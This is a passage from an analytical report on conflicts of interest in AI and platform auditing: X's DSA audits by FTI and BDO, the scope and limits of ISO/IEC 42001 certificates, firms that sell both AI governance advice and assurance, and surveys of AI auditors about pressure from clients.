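Holznagel finds no exception in Article 37 for duties under investigation and rejects several possible excuses. If the material is sensitive, the platform can redact the public report. Auditors might be excused if the platform had refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Facebook cooperated fully. Companies have only a narrow right not to incriminate themselves, and no auditor invoked it. Holznagel also argues that an investigation should lead to more testing, because it gives the auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make direct tests compulsory.

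The auditors have some legal support, since the Commission's regulation lets them reach no conclusion if they explain why. The dispute is over whether an investigation is a good enough explanation. Evidence the auditor hasn't seen could overturn a favourable conclusion, which is a reason to withhold one, but a much weaker reason to leave out a breach the auditor has already documented. An auditor worried about contradicting the Commission could run its tests and publish the results without a verdict.

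This practice probably comes more from the accounting profession than from pressure by any one client, but it suits clients well. A platform under investigation can expect its auditor to say nothing about the duties that worry the Commission most. Albert adds that the gap could last for years if auditors stay silent until every appeal is over.

### FTI audits X

FTI Consulting (2024) did not follow the European Contact Group's advice when it audited X from March to August 2024. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against the platform in December 2023, partly over systemic risks.

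According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data-related risks separately but failed to produce that assessment. FTI also questioned X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI wanted it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks.

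X's safeguards did no better in its audit. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), which reproduces FTI's findings, shows that X judged its safeguards only by how much forbidden content its systems missed and users later reported. FTI concluded that X could not tell whether its measures were reducing risk. X also relied mainly on users to state their own ages, and FTI recommended proper age verification.

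X accepted a fair number of FTI's smaller recommendations. It fixed a contact page that had sent people to the English version, and promised to publish the accuracy of its moderation for each EU language. But it refused to act on the two negative conclusions about systemic risks. X said the law was uncertain and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision, so it would wait for that decision. It gave the same reasons for rejecting recommendations on manipulative design and on its public archive of adverts.

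X wrote "Not applicable" in the space for describing alternative measures. The legal uncertainty was real, but it hardly prevented X from keeping better records or measuring whether its safeguards worked. X had a better argument about age verification. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on protecting children, and X pointed out that the DSA limits how far anyone can require a platform to collect extra personal data to check ages.

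### BDO takes over

X then replaced FTI with BDO, another large accounting firm and a member of the European Contact Group. X and BDO agreed terms on 26 March 2025, according to BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which covers ten months from August 2024.

BDO considered 75 requirements and reached a conclusion of positive or positive with comments on 51. On another 14, X reported that the situation covered by the rule had never come up, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. One of these 14 was the duty to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform as large as X had no such case in ten months, although it may have removed these people under its own rules.

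BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten requirements, including the ones on systemic risks that FTI had judged negatively. It said it could not design adequate tests because the Commission was investigating these requirements and BDO lacked documents explaining the Commission's reasons. BDO wrote that its overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments", but it called the opinion "Negative (Qualified)", even though it had reached no negative conclusion on any requirement. A reader who sees X among the negative opinions of 2025 could easily assume that the auditor had found a breach.

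In its reply, X (2025) listed no recommendations to carry out and pointed out that it would otherwise have received a better opinion. BDO had also given X a favourable conclusion on the article on replies to auditors. That conclusion is defensible because the DSA lets platforms refuse recommendations.

Outsiders cannot check whether BDO's silence was part of its contract, because the public version of the report replaces the whole contract with the word "confidential". BDO also states that, as far as the law allows, it accepts no responsibility to anyone but X, which makes it harder for others who relied on the audit to sue BDO.

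About three months after BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) was its first finding of non-compliance under the DSA. The European Commission found breaches of three articles, and BDO had withheld conclusions on all of them:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulative design (Article 25) | Criticised X for lacking an established process to spot it in new products | No conclusion | Breach, over the blue checkmarks on accounts |
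| Assessing systemic risks (Article 34) | Negative on what the assessment covered; positive with comments on the assessment itself, which was late | No conclusion on either | Still investigating |
| Reducing systemic risks (Article 35) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Keeping a public archive of adverts (Article 39) | Positive with comments on two of its three parts | No conclusion | Breach |
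| Giving researchers access to public data (Article 40) | Compliant | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI does less well in this comparison than its reputation suggests. It cleared X on researchers' access to data, contradicting both the Commission's preliminary findings and its final decision, and it was fairly gentle about the advert archive. So the European Contact Group is right that an auditor can end up disagreeing with the Commission. Still, FTI's report gave the public and regulators findings on these duties that they could check and dispute, which BDO's did not.

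### Was it opinion shopping?

Whether this was opinion shopping depends on why X switched. X named BDO as its auditor in its 2025 reply but did not explain the change. FTI may have declined to continue or asked for a higher fee.

Albert finds the switch from FTI to BDO conspicuous. X had refused FTI's main recommendations, then hired BDO, whose industry body had already advised auditors to stay silent on the same points. X could therefore expect BDO to be less troublesome without asking it for any favour. But X had also argued in 2024 that the Commission should settle these questions before X acted on an auditor's view of them. If X sincerely believed this, it might have chosen BDO for that reason.

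The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and other EU rules on auditing require it from time to time. Besides X, only AliExpress switched between the first two rounds. It had used KPMG, and a citation in Zornetta's article suggests it moved to FTI, the firm X had just dropped. If so, AliExpress was probably not looking for a more lenient auditor.

Booking.com kept Deloitte after what was, by Zornetta's count, the harshest audit of the first round, which also suggests that critical auditors don't routinely lose their clients. It may have done so because the Commission was not investigating it over any of those duties. X was already facing proceedings, so a negative conclusion from its own auditor could have strengthened the case against it.

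The public evidence suggests that X's change of auditor was probably opinion shopping, but the motive is unproven. The most useful missing evidence is what X asked the bidders. If it asked how they would treat duties under investigation and then rejected those willing to reach a conclusion, there would be little doubt. The Commission could try to find out, since it can demand information from platforms.

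X paid both firms, so payment alone does not explain why one criticised it and the other stayed silent. X's freedom to choose its auditor again after one year mattered more. If the DSA had required a minimum term of, say, three years, FTI would have audited X again and could have reported whether its criticisms still held. Nobody outside X has publicly followed up on those criticisms in an audit, and Albert doubts that they still matter much.

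### The third round

The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026, and it is too early to count the audit opinions or the changes of auditor. Some documents were still missing on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

FTI judged for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect children. The site had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning. Unlike X, Pornhub kept an auditor that had criticised it, but it did not change its policy in response.

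The new reports also suggest that clear guidance from the Commission helps. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines. For this one duty, auditors now have something close to the common criteria that the accounting firm Mazars asked for in 2023, and they depend less on each platform's benchmarks.

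Auditors have less guidance on when to withhold a conclusion. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the disclaimers. A year later, the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the DSA is working (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists topics for this evaluation, including complaint handling and codes of conduct but not independent audits. Critics could presumably raise audits anyway.

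More companies will soon have to choose an auditor. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it counted as a search engine, to its list of very large services, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI must therefore pay for a yearly DSA audit of ChatGPT. If its auditor follows the accounting firms' practice and gives no opinion on the design or operation of algorithms, the audit will leave out most of what people want to know about a chatbot.

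## What does a client-paid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not fill that gap, because it covers how a company manages its AI, not how a chatbot behaves. The standard, published in 2023, requires a management system in which the organisation decides who is responsible for its AI, assesses the risks, chooses controls, checks that they work and corrects those that don't.

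The standard sets no level of accuracy, fairness or safety for a model to reach. If a company wants its chatbot to answer 90 per cent of customers' questions correctly, auditors can ask whether it measured the figure, whether it met the target, and what staff did when the figure fell to 87. But they do not have to decide whether 90 per cent is good enough. The standard also "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, though auditors can object if the company lacks a control that its own risk assessment called for.

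### From application to renewal

The company picks a certification body, applies and pays the fees. Two other standards govern the certification process: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements it for AI. Most of the text of both appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that NABCB, India's accreditation body, uses to assess certification bodies.

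In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They point out anything that might count as a failure later, and the company gets time to deal with it. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch people work and sample records to see whether the company follows its own policies. The company knows the dates in advance and can object to individual auditors, but the certification body has to replace them only if the objection is valid.

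A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. For a minor one, the company needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. For a major one, the certification body must verify the fix before it grants a certificate, and must repeat stage 2 if it cannot verify the fix within six months. Auditors may not suggest solutions. They also may not record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", which would be an easy way to favour a client. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the company.

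A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body returns every year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole management system, and audits the whole system again before renewal. It must suspend the certificate of a client that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

Because the company gets several chances to fix problems, refusals should be rare even if auditors are strict. A dissatisfied client can also switch to another certification body. If it transfers an existing certificate, the new body must review how it dealt with earlier nonconformities. But a company that has been refused a certificate could apply to another body as a new applicant. Applicants must disclose any consultants who helped them with the management system, and the list of required information does not include earlier refusals.

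### What the company decides

The company defines which parts of its business the management system covers. ServiceNow, a software company, states that its certificate is "limited to" the system supporting ServiceNow AI. The certification body must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI in question, but a company does not have to include every AI product it sells.

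Next, the company compares its risks with a list of controls in the standard's annex and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it applies. It can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The certificate must cite the version of this statement but does not have to reproduce it. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere cites version 1.2, dated June 2025. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which controls, if any, the company left out.

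A company can also tell the certification body that some records, source code or raw data are too sensitive for the auditors to see. The certification body must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them, and call the audit off if it can't. The certificate does not have to mention what the auditors did not see.

The auditors' full report usually stays private, because the certification body needs the client's written consent to disclose it. Companies can choose to share it, as Microsoft does by offering customers the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, along with the certificate. Even without the client's consent, the certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, except in unusual cases, such as where security is at stake.

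### Reading two certificates

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024. According to AWS, the certificate covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A Transcribe customer can conclude that an auditor examined how AWS manages the service's risks. The certificate does not show how often Transcribe gets words wrong, or whether it makes more errors with some accents.

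The list left out Rekognition, the AWS service that can match faces, and a wrong match can have worse consequences than a bad transcript. It also left out whatever customers build. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that customers are not "automatically certified by association", so a hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on Bedrock cannot claim AWS's certificate for it. The certificate's coverage of Bedrock itself is harder to judge, because AWS can manage how it selects and offers other developers' models, but those developers train them, presumably outside AWS's management system.

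Anthropic's certificate, which Schellman issued, is harder to interpret from what the company has said about it. Anthropic announced the certificate in January 2025, calling it "independent validation" of a framework that includes rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has a testing process and follows it, but the certificate gives little evidence about whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

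The announcement also does not specify which products the certificate covers. An Anthropic support page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of the consumer versions to a different page. This suggests that the consumer versions may be outside the scope but does not prove it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and describes the standard but does not state the scope. A customer who needs to know can check the certificate on Anthropic's Trust Center or ask Schellman.

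A certificate can also outlast the models in use when the auditors visited. Microsoft 365 Copilot was first certified in March 2025. By the next audit a year later, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. A client must report major changes to its management system, but a new model does not necessarily count as one.

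Journalists and companies often describe these certificates as if they applied to products. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* correctly explains that IBM's certificate is for the management system behind its Granite language models, but TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reported that the models themselves "are ISO 42001 certified". Google Cloud likewise describes its cloud platform and the Gemini app as certified. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids clients to imply that a certification body has certified a product, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. Some certification bodies go further. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2023), for Google's energy management, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation.

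### Who checks the certification body?

An accreditation body assesses a certification body's procedures and can watch its auditors at work. For example, the American accreditation body ANAB accredited the certification body Schellman. Accreditation is optional, so a customer should check for it before relying heavily on a certificate.

Certification bodies pay fees to the accreditation bodies that assess them, so the auditee pays at this level too. The commercial pressure is probably weaker here, at least in the EU, where the law gives each member state a single, non-profit accreditation body and certification bodies cannot easily choose another. Companies seeking certificates have more choice. In ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, Linda Moon of BSI, a British certification body, said the AI certification landscape was "becoming crowded".

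To limit the self-review threat, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body, and any company it controls, from selling advice on management systems. The customary two-year wait after a related firm advises a client also applies to an individual auditor who advised the client, and to a certification body that carried out the client's internal audits. A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. These rules matter most for groups that sell both services, such as EY, which says it tested Copilot against ISO/IEC 42001 before Copilot was certified.

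The rules on money are vaguer. A certification body must examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no limit on the share that can come from one client. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, considers it a risk if a certification body has only one client, or one much more important than the rest, and responds with closer surveillance and a review of the body's finances. Under European Accreditation guidance, a salesperson who is paid only if the client passes has a conflict of interest. The guidance keeps that person out of the client's certification but does not ban the commission.

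### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on advice. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not outsource the audits.

The supplement also restricts haggling over the length of an audit. The certification body calculates the time from set tables, and the auditors can divide the hours among themselves but cannot reduce the total. New York City's bias audit rules have no similar restriction, so an employer there can hire the firm that promises the shortest audit.

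Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and some practice at auditing management systems, such as those for quality or information security. Lead auditors are supposed to have experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but information security audits can count instead until the end of 2027. These requirements are probably enough for checking whether a company follows its procedures. They seem too weak for judging whether a frontier developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are any good, although the certification body can bring in technical experts to advise the team.

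ISO (2025) published the supplement in July 2025. AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot had already received their first certificates, so their initial audits took place before these rules were final.

### What evidence is there on certification in practice?

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is uncertain. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives figures for 16 standards, ranging from almost 1.5 million certificates for quality management to 26 for an oil and gas industry standard, but none for this one. Explore Agentic (2026) reports that the consulting firm BCG described itself in January 2026 as among the first hundred organisations certified. The same page counts only ten certificates that the public could verify in April 2026, but that count is clearly too low because it omits Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

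Refusals and withdrawals are harder still to count. Certification bodies must keep records of both, but the records are confidential. The public directory described in BSI's *Certification Business Policy* shows withdrawals only from the last month, so anyone keeping a tally would have to check it every month. Schellman promises in its *ISO Business Policy* to show suspensions in its directory but to keep complaints private unless a court orders otherwise. Accreditation bodies don't normally publish their completed assessments of certification bodies either.

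The results that companies do announce are very good. AWS had no findings in its first surveillance audit, in November 2025. Copilot's March 2026 audit produced no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, and neither had the one before. Microsoft called the March audit a recertification, but Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes it as a surveillance audit, which can be narrower. Large companies have the staff to prepare thoroughly, so clean audits are not suspicious in themselves. But a careless auditor would also report clean results, and companies have little reason to announce bad ones.

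More worryingly, the consultancy E Com Security Solutions claims in its advertising that all its ISO/IEC 42001 clients passed at the first attempt, and that its service typically takes two weeks, from the first assessment to support during the stage 2 audit. Stage 2 auditors are supposed to check that a management system works in practice, but a system that is a few days old has hardly any records to sample. Either these clients already had most of a system in place, or the auditors accepted very little evidence.

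The best-known allegations of certification without a proper audit concern standards related to ISO/IEC 42001. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused Delve, a start-up selling compliance software, of making up evidence for its customers and drafting conclusions that auditors then approved without real checks (*Delve*, 2026). The documents were ISO 27001 certificates, which cover information security, and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a company's security controls. Delve denied the accusations, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that the supposed evidence was standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). The start-up investor Y Combinator reportedly asked Delve to leave its programme (Captain Compliance, *The Delve Scandal*).

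Nobody has accused Delve of faking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the allegations about other standards remain unproven. The allegations are still relevant because ISO 27001 certification follows the same general rules as AI certification. They also describe a conflict of interest: if a software company sends many customers to the same auditor, the auditor may care more about pleasing that company than about any single client. The rules address this conflict only in part.

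No published study shows whether companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer AI failures than similar companies without one. A researcher could compare incidents in the services a company's certificate covers with incidents in the services it excludes, before and after certification. Companies may certify their best-run services first, which would bias the comparison. To test the effect of client payment, an accreditation body could choose and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of stage 2 audits, and compare the nonconformities the two teams found.

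## Can one firm sell both AI governance advice and AI assurance?

Yes, and the largest accounting firms already sell both. The rules that bar certification bodies from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI don't cover most other AI assurance. An accounting firm can help one company set up its AI governance and give an independent opinion on another's without much difficulty, but doing both for the same company and the same system can compromise its independence.

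### What the firms sell

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) moved into this market in 2025. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services, and that accounting firms hoped to repeat their profits from auditing companies' environmental and social claims. PwC (2025) launched its American service, Assurance for AI, the next day.

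The firms separate advice from assurance to different degrees. PwC UK (2025) describes its formal assurance as "distinct from" its existing advice on AI risks, controls and governance. PwC Canada (2025) markets a wider group of "AI Trust" services to "both our advisory and audit clients". In the United States, PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* offers support "from readiness through formal independent assurance". Readiness work usually means finding and fixing gaps before an audit, so this suggests one company could buy both advice and assurance from PwC.

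Deloitte (2026) goes furthest in selling advice and assurance together. In August 2026 it announced a service "combining advisory and assurance services", which includes setting up governance frameworks, redesigning controls and developing a client's AI strategy. EY (2026) offers assurance on AI governance, risk management and controls to companies whether or not it audits their accounts.

KPMG uses the word "assurance" loosely. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists formal, independent assurance against a defined standard as one of the firm's services. But a KPMG brochure describes AI assurance as helping organisations "ensure they have the necessary processes, controls, and procedures", which sounds more like advice. A buyer would have to read the contract to find out whether the work ends in an opinion that outsiders can rely on.

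Smaller accounting firms sell similar combinations. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* offers either to audit a platform or to help it deal with the findings. The choice matters because the DSA bars an auditor from selling a platform related advice in the 12 months before or after the audit.

A software company can also combine the roles by selling an employer a program for managing its AI compliance and then auditing the employer's hiring tool for bias. New York City's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or distribute the hiring tool, but compliance software is a different product, so selling it probably would not disqualify the auditor. However, if the auditor relied on records or calculations from that software, the company would be checking its own product.

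### An adviser returns as the auditor

Suppose an insurer pays an accounting firm £300,000 to design a process for approving AI tools, and the firm finishes in March 2026. Staff score each tool from 1 to 5 on five questions, such as how much money is at stake, and any tool that scores more than 15 in total needs thorough testing. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about their policies scores 14, mainly because it does not decide claims, so nobody tests it. During the year it wrongly tells 400 customers that their policies do not cover flood damage, and some of them never claim.

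In March 2027 the insurer asks the same firm for an assurance report on the process. If the firm checks only whether staff followed the process, it will find nothing wrong with the chatbot, because staff scored and exempted it correctly under the rules. To find the problem, the firm has to check whether the questions and the cut-off were adequate. It would then have to report that its own design was defective, and the insurer might ask for its £300,000 back.

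This is the self-review threat, and it can arise even when everyone is honest. The people who chose the cut-off of 15 presumably had reasons for it, and they or their colleagues are likely to still find those reasons convincing a year later. An outside auditor might also miss the flaw, but would have no past decision to defend.

### What the accountants' code requires

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) has separate independence rules for assurance other than audits and reviews of accounts. These rules would apply to the insurer's report.

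The strictest rule forbids the firm to take on management responsibility for whatever it is assuring. That includes setting the client's policies, deciding which recommendations to carry out, and taking responsibility for designing or running internal controls. The firm can give advice if the client makes the decisions. The client must appoint someone with suitable skills to oversee the work, but that person doesn't need enough expertise to do the work themselves. An insurer that knows little about AI could therefore approve almost everything the firm proposed, and the firm would still count as having only advised.

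IESBA gives designing IT controls and then assuring a report on them as an example of work that might create a self-review threat. It does not ban the combination. What the accounting firm must do depends on its role:

| The firm's role in the insurer's process | What the code requires before the firm accepts the assurance work |
|---|---|
| It still runs the process | Finish or hand over the role within a short time, use safeguards where necessary, and discuss the matter with the client |
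| It ran the process during the year under review but has stopped | Reduce the threat to an acceptable level, or decline |
| It only advised on the design, and the insurer made the decisions | Assess the self-review threat, apply safeguards if necessary, and decline if they are not enough |

Even if the insurer asked for a report that starts in April 2026, after the design was finished, the firm would still have to consider whether its earlier work threatened its independence. Unlike the certification rules, the code sets no waiting period after which that work stops mattering.

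The usual safeguards are to have different people do the advice and the assurance, or to have someone who wasn't involved in the advice review the work. These help prevent the original designers' pride in their work from biasing the assurance, but they help less with financial pressure, because a separate team still works for a firm that could lose a client or face a claim. The firm itself decides whether the safeguards are enough, based on what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude.

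The code is stricter about how firms charge. It prohibits assurance fees that depend on the result. IESBA also accepts that any fee the client negotiates and pays creates a threat to independence, which the firm must assess before it takes the work. A client that provides a large share of the firm's total income creates a threat even if someone else pays for the assurance. This matters for proposals to have a regulator pay AI auditors, because an auditor could still depend on the company it audits for consulting income. The code sets no percentage limit on a client's share of the firm's income for this kind of assurance.

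In Britain, accountants face few extra restrictions. *Ethical requirements in assurance engagements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that the national ethical standard for auditors does not apply to most other assurance work. Senior staff also do not have to leave an assurance client after a fixed number of years. By contrast, firms that audit the financial statements of listed companies and other public interest entities may not sell those clients any service that might create a self-review threat, according to ICAEW's *2025 Code of Ethics and auditor independence*.

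### Who binds everybody else?

The accountants' code does not bind a software company or a consultancy with no accountants. Such a provider has to follow its contract with the client and any law that requires the audit. If it issues accredited certificates, it must also follow the certification rules. A voluntary assessment may have no independence rule beyond what the provider promises.

That leaves much of the market uncovered. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain and estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people. It calls the quality of their work "currently unclear". The government considered accrediting assurance firms but judged the market too immature, partly because there were too few standards to accredit them against. It decided to start with a voluntary code of ethics for individual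 practitioners. The roadmap lists the market's four main problems as quality, skills, access to information and innovation, and does not mention conflicts of interest separately.

A consortium that the government set up in June 2026 is writing the code, which is due within the consortium's first year. BCS, the computing institute leading the work, says in *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* that the code should cover independence and accountability, and that people will probably show they follow it through a professional register. BSI, a founding member, knows the subject well, but it sells AI certification and algorithm audits, so it also has a commercial interest in what the code allows.

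A voluntary code will achieve little unless breaking it has consequences. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that professional associations investigate complaints and remove members from their registers when appropriate, and that oversight bodies publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. It also suggests requiring assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer it. An insurer that had to pay for bad audits would have a financial reason to ask whether auditors were checking their own firm's advice.

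### Is it worth letting one firm do both?

The best argument for letting one firm sell both services is that few people can do this work. British assurance providers told the government that they struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and AI governance, and that they mostly train auditors themselves. If a rule barred advisers from later auditing the same client, a company with an unusual system might find no competent auditor left. This argument is fairly strong for specialised testing but weaker for checking whether staff followed a procedure, which many firms can do.

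A firm that has advised a client also knows where to look. The UK government found that assurance providers often struggle to get information about the systems they assess, because clients worry about confidentiality or don't keep good records. An adviser has already had to get this information. In the insurance example, the designer would know that everything depends on the cut-off of 15. But the insurer could give the designer's working papers to another auditor, who would then learn much of what the designer knows without having the same conflict of interest.

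Using one firm should also be cheaper, since the client does not have to pay a second firm to learn how its systems work. But the client can then threaten to withdraw the advisory work as well as the assurance work. Suppose the accounting firm earns £100,000 a year from the assurance report and £1 million from advising the insurer on AI. If it loses both contracts over a critical report, it loses £1.1 million a year, compared with £100,000 for a firm that did only the assurance.

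Even £1.1 million is a tiny part of a Big Four firm's total income, but it may matter a great deal to the partner in charge. IESBA recognises this problem and suggests that a partner's pay should not depend significantly on the client's fees, but only as an example of a safeguard.

One firm can reasonably sell both services to different clients, and can probably assure a client's AI after advising that client on something unrelated. The case for letting it judge its own design is much weaker. KPMG went to an outside body, Schellman, for its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and now offers clients a "roadmap" to similar success. A client that takes KPMG's advice can likewise hire someone else to check the result.

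### Known conflicts and possible ones

The clearest evidence that firms are mixing advice, software and assurance comes from security reports, not AI. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, warned in *Business arrangements with SOC tool providers* (April 2026) that its members increasingly have business arrangements with companies that sell software for SOC 2 reports, and that these can seriously threaten compliance with its ethics code. In a typical arrangement, the accountant examines the software company's customers. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) adds that the same concerns may apply to other assurance work, which would include AI assurance.

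The institute has also told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect the work of other firms, to examine SOC 2 reports more closely. Its vice president for ethics, Carl Mayes, said in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside software without using enough of their own judgment. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that a firm's independence could come into question if the company referring its clients promises them favourable results. These warnings show that the profession takes the problem seriously, but neither they nor the unproven allegations against Delve establish how many reports were wrong.

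KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* advises buyers to check whether an auditor has ties to a software provider. The advice is sensible, but KPMG also sells SOC reports and would benefit if buyers became warier of cheaper competitors.

Outsiders can see only possible conflicts of interest in AI assurance. EY, which tested Microsoft's Copilot before Copilot was certified, has a strategic alliance with Microsoft and has built its auditing software on Microsoft's technology. The accountants' code usually allows a firm to buy a client's technology on normal terms, but not to have a significant joint business with an assurance client. Whether the joint-business rule applied to EY depends on what the alliance involves and whether the Copilot work was formal assurance or advice. No public evidence shows that EY broke the rule.

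KPMG's relationship with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, raises a similar question. AIUC certified one of KPMG's AI systems, KPMG joined the group that helps shape AIUC's standard, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" (KPMG). If KPMG became an important source of business for AIUC, AIUC would have a reason to be lenient when it next certifies a KPMG system, though so far that is only a possibility.

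There seems to be no public example of a firm assuring AI governance that it had designed, and no regulator or professional body appears to have punished a firm for doing so. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the code requires a firm to record how it dealt with a significant threat, but the record stays in the firm's files. If the report is going to a regulator, IESBA encourages the firm to disclose a self-review threat to that regulator and to the client. It does not require the firm to tell other readers, so the insurer's customers could read a favourable report without learning who had chosen the cut-off of 15.

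## What do AI auditors say about pressure from clients?

Audit firms keep their files private, so one way to study client pressure is to ask the auditors. In the studies that have done this, auditors complain freely that clients limit what they can see and publish. None of the studies describes an auditor who admitted changing a conclusion to please a client, but few auditors would admit this even if it were common.

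### Who the researchers asked

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people at 189 organisations connected with AI auditing and sent all the organisations a survey. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed people who audit companies' AI for bias, privacy and similar concerns. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for AI auditing and interviewed people who build or use them.

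| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them | What they asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | 152 survey respondents, of whom 56 had worked on an audit; ten interviews | Their own list of people and organisations in the field | Methods, standards, barriers, harm to the public, preferred regulation |
| Schiff and colleagues | 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries, interviewed between April and August 2022 | LinkedIn, company websites and personal contacts; 100 people invited | Scope, clients' motives, audit work, who gets consulted, ethical principles, challenges, recommendations |
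| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 people at 24 organisations | Professional contacts, who sometimes referred them to others | Tools, methods, obstacles, unmet needs |

In these studies, client pressure came up when auditors described their work and its obstacles. None of the studies was designed to measure it, so they can show what forms it takes but not how often it occurs. They also cover an earlier market, before any platform had published a DSA audit.

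The samples also differ. Schiff and colleagues interviewed only people in the private sector, and 18 of the 23 organisations audited other companies. Ojewale and colleagues included journalists, academics and campaigners, many of whom investigate companies that have not hired them.

### Why companies hire an auditor

According to Schiff and colleagues, clients mostly wanted to prepare for regulation or protect their reputation. Of 324 remarks about motives, 104 concerned regulation and 69 concerned reputation, though talkative interviewees count for more in these totals. Interviewees mentioned the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, more than any other law. Some clients also wanted better models, or had a senior manager who cared about the subject.

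These motives could lead to quite different audits. A company preparing for a future law has a reason to find its problems early, while one responding to a scandal may mainly want something reassuring to show people.

The auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed ranked companies' reluctance to have an audit and the cost of one as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees repeated what O'Neil had told The Markup, that lawyers advise companies not to look for problems they might then have to fix. But a civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that fear of liability was one of the main reasons organisations contracted audits out.

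### Negotiating the work, and hoping for more

Auditors told Schiff and colleagues that they agreed the scope with the client and often renegotiated it during the audit. Hope for more auditing and consulting work from the same client was common, but the interviews don't show whether it changed any findings.

Some of this work was hardly auditing. Several interviewees built models for clients to improve accuracy or reduce bias, and let the client choose the trade-off between the two. If they later audited those models, they would face a self-review threat, because they would be assessing their own work. Many interviewees acknowledged that they might not be doing "true" auditing.

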